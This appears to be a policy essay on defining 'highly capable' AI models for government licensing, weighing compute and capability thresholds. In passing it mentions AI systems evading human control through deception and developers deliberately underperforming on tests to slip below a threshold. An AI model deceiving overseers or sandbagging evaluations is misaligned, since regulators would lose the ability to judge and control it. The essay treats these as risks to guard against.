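# Defining "highly capable" AI models for licensing, and who should supply the knowledge to set the threshold

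## What did Microsoft propose, and what would a licensing threshold do?

AI licensing is a proposal to require developers to get a government's permission before they train or release certain very advanced AI models. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks in roughly this way. The proposal reached the US Senate in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model. Microsoft endorsed the proposal nine days after it reached the Senate. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023), Microsoft's vice chair and president, asked governments to license a small class of models that he called "highly capable". He conceded that defining the class would take months of work and offered Microsoft's knowledge to help governments do it.

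The models at issue are foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that the developer, or anyone else with access, can adapt to many tasks. Language models of this kind are usually trained first to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that this simple approach produces surprisingly broad abilities, including translation, summarising and writing code. A system that only recommends videos or only generates music is narrow by comparison. Legislators can regulate mortgage software according to its purpose, but that is harder with a model like GPT-4, which could write a poem, a political speech or a computer program, depending on who was using it.

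### Licences and weaker duties

A licence is a permission that a developer must hold before it acts. The government can refuse it, attach conditions to it or take it away. Registration, notification and reporting rules are weaker, though they look similar on paper, because a developer that has complied with them can proceed without waiting for approval. Under a registration rule, a developer enters itself or its model on a list. Under a notification rule, it tells the government before it does something, such as start a large training run. Under a reporting rule, it hands over information at set times or after set events, much as American securities law makes companies disclose financial information every quarter and every year.

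People confuse these duties with licensing partly because a licensing system usually includes them. For example, Smith wanted licence holders to give advance notice of large training runs, and he suggested that data centres report heavy use of computing power. He also backed a public register of high-risk AI systems that did not involve licences.

Anderljung and colleagues separate licensing from ordinary supervision by its timing. A supervisory authority can fine a developer after it breaks a rule, whereas a licensing body checks before the developer acts. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI work, and only where other methods look inadequate. They also distinguish a licence to deploy from a licence to develop. Deployment licences resemble the approval of medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing. Development licences have fewer precedents, but Anderljung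 and colleagues cite two from the United States. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold the riskiest pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, assess security risks and accept inspections. The argument for licensing development is that someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also tend to use unreleased models internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

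The threshold is the test that determines who needs a licence. The licence's conditions are what the holder must then do, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft.

A legislature could in principle set the threshold and the conditions independently, but the type of licence narrows the choice of threshold quite a lot. A developer that needs a licence to train has to know, before the model exists, whether it will meet the threshold. The developer can add up the computing power it plans to use, but it can't test abilities the model doesn't yet have. Anderljung and colleagues therefore ask that any legal definition covering development let people work out in advance whether a planned model falls under it. This is easier to determine if the licence applies only to release, because there is time to test the finished model.

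Mistakes also do more harm under licensing than under the weaker duties, so a threshold that is good enough for reporting may not be good enough for licensing. A harmless developer caught by accident under a notification rule sends an unnecessary form, but under a licensing rule it has to stop and wait. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold escapes every condition of the licence, however well drafted.

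### The blueprint of 25 May 2023

Smith's paper makes five points, and the third covers the licensing of models. He pictures AI as a stack of layers, with applications at the top, trained models in the middle and data centres at the bottom. He thinks existing law is often enough for applications. For example, laws that bar a bank from discriminating in mortgage lending still apply when it uses AI. But he wants new law for the most powerful models and the data centres they run on, and a new government agency to administer it.

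Smith wants to leave alone the "rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today" and regulate only the few that are very advanced or that redefine the frontier. He describes these models more than he defines them. They learn from internet-scale datasets and handle new tasks without further preparation, and he gives GPT-4 as an example. As developers scaled the models up, abilities appeared that Microsoft had not predicted and could not have observed in smaller versions. Sometimes the company learned the outer limits of a model only through controlled releases to users. Smith gives this unpredictability as a reason to regulate, but it is also likely to cause trouble for any threshold that depends on knowing what a model can do.

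Microsoft attached three commitments to the proposal:

- It would share its specialised knowledge about advanced models to help governments define the threshold. Smith added that other leading developers would need to do the same.
- It would support governments in working out what a developer must do to obtain a licence.
- It would support enforcement, which in Smith's view meant licensing the operators of AI data centres too.

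The model licence conditions he sketched include risk assessments for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, testing by internal and external experts before release, and monitoring afterwards. He wanted licence holders and the regulator to share information steadily. He also wanted the regime to support cooperation between countries, because anyone who has a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) can easily move them across a border.

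A data centre operator would need its own licence, which would require it to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly to comply with export controls. Developers of powerful models would have to use licensed data centres, whether they rented them or built their own. Smith suggests that operators might report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. A compute threshold suits this part of the plan fairly well, because an operator can see how much computing a customer buys but often won't know what the resulting model can do.

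Microsoft would itself have needed such a licence. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, and Microsoft ran GPT-4 for customers on its Azure cloud.

Smith is less clear about when the licence for a model applies. In the text, it is a licence to develop or deploy. In the chart, he ties the model layer to a licence for deployment and puts permission to train on the data centre layer. This may be loose drafting in an early proposal, but it matters for the threshold because a model's capabilities can only be tested after training.

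In discussing the threshold, Smith calls the amount of compute used in training "one tractable proxy for model capabilities". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the law is meant to regulate. Smith adds that this proxy is imperfect in several ways and unlikely to last, especially as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute or new architectures replace the current ones.

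He thinks a threshold based on capabilities would be more durable but "unquestionably more complex". Someone would have to do more research to define the capabilities that indicate high ability in areas that matter to safety and security, or that represent breakthroughs people need to understand better before going further. In the meantime, he suggests governments might start with a compute threshold as the best option available, and commit to a programme of work to turn it into a capability-based threshold "in short order".

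Smith gives no number of operations, no list of capabilities and no date. Elsewhere in the same paper he is more forthcoming. For AI that controls critical infrastructure, he offers four draft criteria:

- The system affects large networks.
- It handles physical inputs and outputs.
- It runs with some autonomy.
- It poses a significant risk of large-scale harm.

He leaves the definition of that class to the government. The US government already keeps a list of 16 critical sectors, but there was no comparable list to start from for highly capable models.

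Compute is tolerable in Smith's scheme because it is temporary, so the work on capabilities has to be finished "in short order". If that work took ten years, the law would rely all that time on a proxy that Smith himself expected to fail.

Microsoft later repeated the offer to share its knowledge in national editions of the blueprint, including one for India.

### Altman's testimony and the other proposals of 2023

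The call that Microsoft endorsed came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so the two companies were not independent voices. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", which leaves open whether the government could refuse anything. His spoken testimony was firmer. According to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he asked for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away.

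Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia then pointed out that any such law would need to define its scope, and asked Altman to propose a definition. Altman answered that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of compute, which would have to go up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He said he would prefer capability thresholds, which he thought harder to write but more accurate, and he left the choice of capabilities to the senators. Smith published roughly the same position nine days later.

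When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman first offered to follow up with the senator's office. He then gave two examples, a model that can persuade, manipulate or influence people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents. One can at least imagine a test for help with biological agents, but influence over beliefs is a matter of degree, and that example, read literally, would arguably have covered chatbots already on sale.

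In Hendrix's transcript, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI and not the technology itself, and that existing agencies could handle much of this. Under questioning, she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that regulating uses would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or produce something close to election fraud.

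Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before any company released a product to about a hundred million people. This would in effect set the threshold by number of users, which a regulator could count without measuring compute or capability. But it would miss a dangerous model that only a few people used.

In July, the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues named this class "frontier AI models" and defined it more fully, as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks with catastrophic effects, and evading human control through deception. The paper's 24 authors included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and several people from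 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they did not necessarily all endorse every claim.

The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the proposed safety practices apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition therefore has to cover models that may turn out to be harmless. The drawback is that a regulator must estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before it knows whether the rule applies. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator might identify such development by looking for more training compute than any deployed system had used. Smith had combined danger and novelty in a single sentence about dangerous areas "or" breakthroughs, but a model might be new in many harmless ways, and a dangerous one might only repeat what an earlier model could do.

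Anderljung and colleagues say their definition is too imprecise for regulation. They mention a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, as one simple option.

By September, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, had released a framework for an AI law that began with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Licensing requirements would include registering information about models and would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework also mentions audits of companies seeking licences, so the senators probably did mean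 that companies would need permission, but the draft doesn't clearly distinguish licensing from registration. Nor does "sophisticated" set a usable threshold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that appropriate licensing of AI developers would first require definitions of key elements.

People who supported licensing, or at least took it seriously, did not agree on whether GPT-4 should need a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley named it as a model they wanted to cover, and Smith used it to illustrate what "highly capable" meant. Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing as AI approached artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the foundation models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks, and that licensing them could burden developers disproportionately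 to the risk.

Smith appeared before the same subcommittee on 12 September. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step", supported its licensing regime, and again asked for licences for highly capable models and the cloud infrastructure beneath them. He also told the senators that most AI models, including those that recognise patterns in images, needed no new legislation, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that covers facial recognition. This time he offered no way to identify highly capable models, and he mentioned neither the compute threshold nor the plan to replace it.

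Congress moved slowly. In September 2024 the framework was still only a proposal, according to an archived copy, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a bill that would make advanced AI developers submit their systems for testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Altman's emphasis had shifted by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and testified on the same panel as Smith. Fortune (2025) found his testimony "worlds away" from his request for a licensing agency two years before.

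Microsoft's proposal did not settle what the test should be or whose knowledge should set it. Smith and Altman had given an order of preference, but neither a number nor a settled list of capabilities. Smith proposed that developers share what they knew and governments define the threshold, which assumes that governments can judge what they receive. Blumenthal was not confident that they could. In the May hearing that Hendrix transcribed, he warned that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Senator John Kennedy had already asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend some people who could.

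## Why is "highly capable" hard to define in law?

A licensing law has to turn "highly capable" into a test that a developer can apply to a particular model. Before setting the numerical threshold, the subject of most public argument, drafters have to decide which property the test should capture, what to compare it with, what counts as one model, and which mistakes are tolerable. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, called separating frontier models from clearly harmless ones a "thorny definitional challenge".

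### General, dangerous or new

"Highly capable" could mean that a model does many things well, that it can do something dangerous, or that nobody yet knows what it can do. A model can fit one of these descriptions without the others, but the largest models often fit all three, which makes it easy to mistake these meanings for a single property.

In 2022 researchers took MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering medicines, and reversed its goal so that it looked for toxic molecules. It proposed more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. MegaSyn has almost no general ability, so a law aimed at general ability would miss it. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow tools from their definition because they think more targeted rules would suit them better. That is reasonable as long as someone writes those rules. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) still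 described small models, especially those intended to be harmful, as a known but neglected problem. GPT-4 was the opposite case in 2023. It had broad ability, but Anderljung and colleagues thought none of its capabilities posed a severe risk.

A law could also target novelty directly. The Institute for Law and AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this to the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a manufacturer needs a licence to make any "new chemical substance". The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on the list counts as new. Similarly, a model would stop needing a licence once regulators understood it well enough.

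Understanding a model doesn't make it safe. If regulators establish that a model helps amateurs make nerve agents, the model is no longer unfamiliar, but it is presumably the one they would most want licensing to cover. Models are also harder to list than chemicals, because a chemist can determine whether two samples are the same substance, but there is no equally clear test for whether two models are the same. The Institute's paper acknowledges that regulators would need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a set procedure for classifying models.

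Combining the properties doesn't avoid the choice. If the law covers any model that is general, dangerous or new, it will apply to nearly everything a large developer releases. If it covers only models with all three properties, it will exclude both MegaSyn and the well-understood nerve-agent model.

### Compared with what?

The EU's AI Act uses a relative test. A general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read this as a standard that rises as the best models improve, reasoning that legislators would have named a date if they had meant the best models at that date.

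If the law defines "highly capable" by comparison with the most advanced models, the definition can stop covering a dangerous model. Suppose one of the best models of 2026 can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If thirty models are better by 2028, the old model no longer matches the most advanced ones and falls outside the definition, even though its abilities haven't changed.

This is arguably the right result, but only if the thirty better models are widely available. Bateman and colleagues want developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already get from search engines or other models. Fist and colleagues similarly suggest that one more system adds little risk if systems with the same abilities are already widely available. If licence conditions have kept the better models behind access controls, however, the old model may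 be the first with its abilities that anyone can download.

A relative test also requires developers to know how their models compare with their rivals', which is hard because companies keep unreleased models secret. And some models will always need a license under such a test, even if every model is harmless.

A fixed threshold avoids these problems but covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total computing power available for AI, estimates how much of it will go to training, and divides that among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Its median estimate of the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 operations, the estimate rises from zero to 81, with an interval of 45 to 148.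 A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year over 2025–2028.

The first two sets of numbers are running totals and the last is an annual count, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The median total above 10^25 grows by 22 models in 2025 and by 48 in 2028, so the annual increase still more than doubles. The forecast is also quite uncertain. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data that included those years, so this is a fairly weak test. Their database covers only notable models, which probably makes the counts too low.

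A fixed threshold may be right even if the number of models above it keeps growing. If models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, all 81 of them need licences, and the regulator needs more staff. If the danger comes from a model being ahead of all the others, a relative threshold makes more sense. Kumar and Manning leave open where the danger comes from, and the choice between the two thresholds depends mainly on that.

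One draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, extended to models reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. This would have kept the required ability fixed as the compute needed to reach it fell. However, according to the Institute's paper, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that apparently didn't exist.

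### One model or several?

A developer might train a base model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) to follow instructions, connect it to a web browser, and sell the result as an app. The law could apply to the base model, the fine-tuned version, the version with browser access, the app or the company.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and finds about twice as many definitions of "AI system" as of "AI model". It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, such as an interface. It illustrates why the distinction matters with AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them and not the underlying model because it found that components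 they had added brought out the behaviour. A court can work out which components were responsible after the harm has happened, but a licensing authority has to decide beforehand who needs permission.

Heim and Koessler suggest counting only the compute used in the main training run, but setting the threshold according to what the finished product can do, because that is what users get. This works reasonably well when the same company does the main training run and finishes the product.

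Training compute works less well as a measure of capability when another company modifies the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improvements made after training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

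Suppose the licensing threshold is 10^26 training operations and a developer releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25. A second company fine-tunes it with at most another 3 × 10^23 operations, and the improvement on the relevant benchmarks equals that from a fivefold increase in training compute. The model now performs on those benchmarks like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has crossed the threshold.

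Modifications can also remove safeguards, sometimes by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. It isn't obvious who should be responsible for this. The original developer has more money and knows the model better, but it can't foresee every change, and it loses control once anyone can download the weights. The modifier knows what it changed but may know little about the original model. Licensing every modifier is hardly practical, because the Hugging Face model library alone reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

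Williams and colleagues would first require original developers to account for likely modifications. If that proved insufficient, they would regulate a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk had become unacceptable. Such a modifier would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

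This is a sensible way to keep the numbers down, but it doesn't cover the fine-tuned model in the example above, because the original model was never regulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a less advanced model could become unacceptably risky if enhanced enough. They also report that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, which is some reason to accept the gap for now.

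*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A company covered as a whole can't avoid regulation by calling a model a new version or a different product. But a small firm that modifies a downloaded model would presumably not be covered.

### What mistakes cost

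A definition is over-inclusive if it catches cases that don't need regulating, given the purpose of the rule, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Any proxy will produce both kinds of error.

In this invented example, developers release 100 models in a year, and four are dangerous: two very large general models, a mid-sized model fine-tuned for cyberattacks, and a biology tool that took little compute to train. The regulator can set a high or low compute threshold. Complying with a reporting duty costs $50,000 per model, and getting a licence costs $20 million, mostly because of delay.

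| | High bar | Low bar |
|---|---|---|
| Models caught | 10 | 60 |
| Dangerous models caught | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless models wrongly included | 8 | 57 |
| Dangerous models wrongly excluded | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of wrong inclusions under a reporting duty | $0.4 million | $2.85 million |
| Cost of wrong inclusions under a licence | $160 million | $1.14 billion |

Lowering the threshold catches the cyberattack model along with 49 more harmless ones. The extra cost is about $2.5 million under a reporting duty and $980 million under a licence. A licence gives more protection for each dangerous model caught. But even if it were ten times as likely as a report to prevent the harm, wrongly including a harmless model would cost 400 times as much. So on these numbers, the threshold can include far more harmless models under a reporting duty than under a licence.

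A low bar for licensing can still make sense. Someone who expects the cyberattack model to cause $5 billion of damage would pay $980 million to stop it. I expect much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from differences in how much harm people expect, which better measurement won't settle by itself.

Neither threshold covers the biology tool. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need roughly 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a very large number of developers. A separate rule for such tools is probably better.

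Heim and Koessler conclude that crude proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements should, all else equal, come with a higher threshold. A law can also reduce the harm of wrongly including a model by letting its provider contest the classification. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. This helps, though it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

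### Notice, checking and revision

A developer needs to know from a definition whether it applies to them. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) traces the requirements of precision and understandability to this vagueness doctrine and to the EU's principle of legal certainty. It adds two requirements from good legislative practice: a definition should be easy to apply using information people normally have, and it should still work as technology changes.

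Schuett found that existing definitions of AI were flexible but imprecise. The two traits are probably linked, since vague terms rarely go out of date. "Highly capable" would also be flexible but imprecise, while a threshold set as a number of operations is precise but goes out of date quickly.

Vague criteria can leave developers without notice of what is restricted. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the US administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". ARI is arguing for legislation, so its account isn't neutral, but if it is right, developers can't tell in advance what will get a model blocked. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem with proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. He asks whether using a coding agent to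 improve a training pipeline would count.

For US law, the Institute's paper suggests that Congress put a broad definition in the statute and that an agency supply and update the technical detail. Statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to challenge in court, but Congress passes them slowly and has less specialised expertise. Agencies can write and revise detailed rules more easily, though they generally need statutory authority to do so.

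US export controls on supercomputers show how a legal definition can fall behind the technology it covers. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

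Agencies are faster than Congress but still slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposed change, invite and answer comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. Reaching the final rule can take several months to several years, and White House review of significant rules typically adds several months. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow eightfold during an 18-month rulemaking. Congress can shorten the process by statute, and agencies can sometimes skip steps for "good cause".

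Courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies. Until 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Institute's paper illustrates the change with an energy law covering any "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy applied the law to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, and in 2011 the court deferred to the department. Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself what "small" means, and it could do the same with "highly capable".

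Congress can largely avoid this difficulty by explicitly telling an agency to define "highly capable". But a narrow instruction may let the agency change only the number of operations in a compute threshold, not replace compute with another measure. A very broad instruction could conflict with the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over, is easy to satisfy now, but the Supreme Court may tighten it.

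The paper describes a hypothetical licensing statute that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency starts with a compute threshold, then adds a capability threshold ten years later, when developers find a way to train very capable systems with little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised the addition. Smith's 2023 proposal involved much the same move from compute to capability, so a US version would be safer from such a challenge if Congress wrote the planned switch into the statute from the start. The paper dates from soon after the veto of SB 1047, so it doesn't cover later rulings.

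### Criteria for judging a threshold

Most of the following criteria come from Heim and Koessler's list of desirable features, which they use to assess training compute. The last criterion also reflects Schuett's requirement of flexibility.

- The threshold tracks risk. Models above it are more likely to cause severe harm than models below it.
- Developers know in advance whether they will cross it, which for a licence to train means before training.
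- Developers can measure it at reasonable cost, and outsiders can check the result.
- It is hard to game. A developer can't get below the line by, for example, moving work to a subsidiary or doing badly on a test on purpose, while keeping a model that is just as dangerous.
- The regulator can update it quickly, and has the legal authority to change the measure as well as the number.

These criteria conflict. A direct estimate of the harm a model could cause would track risk best, but would be very hard to measure and nearly impossible to know before training. Tracking risk matters more for a licence than for a reporting duty, because wrongly requiring a licence is a more serious mistake than wrongly requiring a report.

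## Can training compute set the threshold?

Most drafters first chose training compute as their measure, and it does well on several of Heim and Koessler's criteria. It is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts, because a run that uses tens of thousands of chips for months has to be planned in detail. The calculation takes little effort, and the company that supplies the chips can check part of it without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler add that training cost rises with compute. At the rental prices they assumed in 2024, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms from regulation.

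The link between compute and risk is less clear. The argument for it relies on scaling laws. Researchers trained models of many sizes, measured each one's loss (a score for how badly it predicts text), and found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk because people can misuse them for worse things and come to rely on them more.

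Training compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts the model's abilities or the risk it poses. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and on some tasks performance got worse with scale before it improved. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society could withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as a proxy for a proxy, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Definitions based on such proxies tend to serve their purpose less well over time, especially once developers have a reason to keep their compute low.

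### Counting the operations

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word. The factor of 6 reflects the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in several American measures.

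The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for each other. If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. They would pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 290.

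The developer knows every quantity in both formulas. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out, how fast they are and how long the customer had them. It usually won't know the number of parameters or tokens, and it may have to guess the utilisation. Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note written while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, puts utilisation at 30% to 40% in most cases. For the cluster above, this range gives 2.3 to 3.1 × 10^25, which is between the two thresholds. But with 35,000 chips it gives 8.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so whether the run crosses 10^26 depends on the actual utilisation, which only the developer can supply.

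Bas suggests that auditors compare the training compute a developer reports with its budget, its logs and the size of its model and dataset. He would treat surprisingly good results from little compute as a possible sign of false reporting. This was a better test in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since found many honest ways to get such results.

The formulas also leave some choices open. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that no policy at the time specified how to count a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 operations, and counting only the active ones gives 4.5 × 10^24. The EU's threshold lies between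 the two. Hooker recommends including every expert because they all contribute to performance, but a law that refers to operations performed would more naturally mean the lower figure.

Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method isn't critical while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for an error of a third but is less convincing for a factor of 20, which equals more than two years of growth.

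### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. The table shows how different rates would affect a threshold of 10^26, assuming the regulator chose it because of what a model trained with that much compute could do.

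| Improvement per year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Months until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 |
| 20× | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a developer could match the model with about a ninth of the compute after two years. Nobody knows the rate precisely.

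The 6× and 9× figures come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that ability depends on compute in this way:

ability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much ability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each family differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

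The range around this estimate is 1× to 50×. Since k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in k change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and an improvement of 4× a year, whereas Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

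A regulator worried about dangerous abilities spreading needs to know how quickly followers can catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates this more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the post fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 each year. A weighted average implies a factor of 60, but its weights were chosen by judgement. For the following year, the post forecasts a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

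In a discussion of the post, Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the paper with Ho, agreed that the older estimate of 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. But he thought the post's figures were too high. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient than they are. Some also use much more compute when they answer, which their training totals don't include. Ho and colleagues left out models that learned from larger ones, which understates progress because such learning is one of the main ways followers catch up. A rate between 6× and 20× a year seems a reasonable working guess for a regulator, and at those rates a threshold of 10^26 would need to fall tenfold in 9 to 15 months.

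Efficiency may also not improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For very small training runs, of 10^16 operations, a decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the decade. The paper attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 scale (measured in logarithms) to the transformer replacing an older design called the LSTM, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. The figures for 2023 are extrapolations from smaller experiments, so they may be wrong. But if progress does come mostly from a few large changes, a compute threshold could work tolerably for years and then fail soon after someone invents a new architecture, whereas Heim and Koessler expected any breakdown to be gradual.

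### Compute spent outside the main training run

Developers used to do nearly all of a model's training in one large run, called pre-training. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only this run. They said that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training normally adds about 1% to total compute, and that recounting after every fine-tuning would be impractical. The largest addition they knew of for any sizeable model was about 14%.

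The second of these arguments has weakened since 2024 because of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024, up to late 2025, was a reasoning model.

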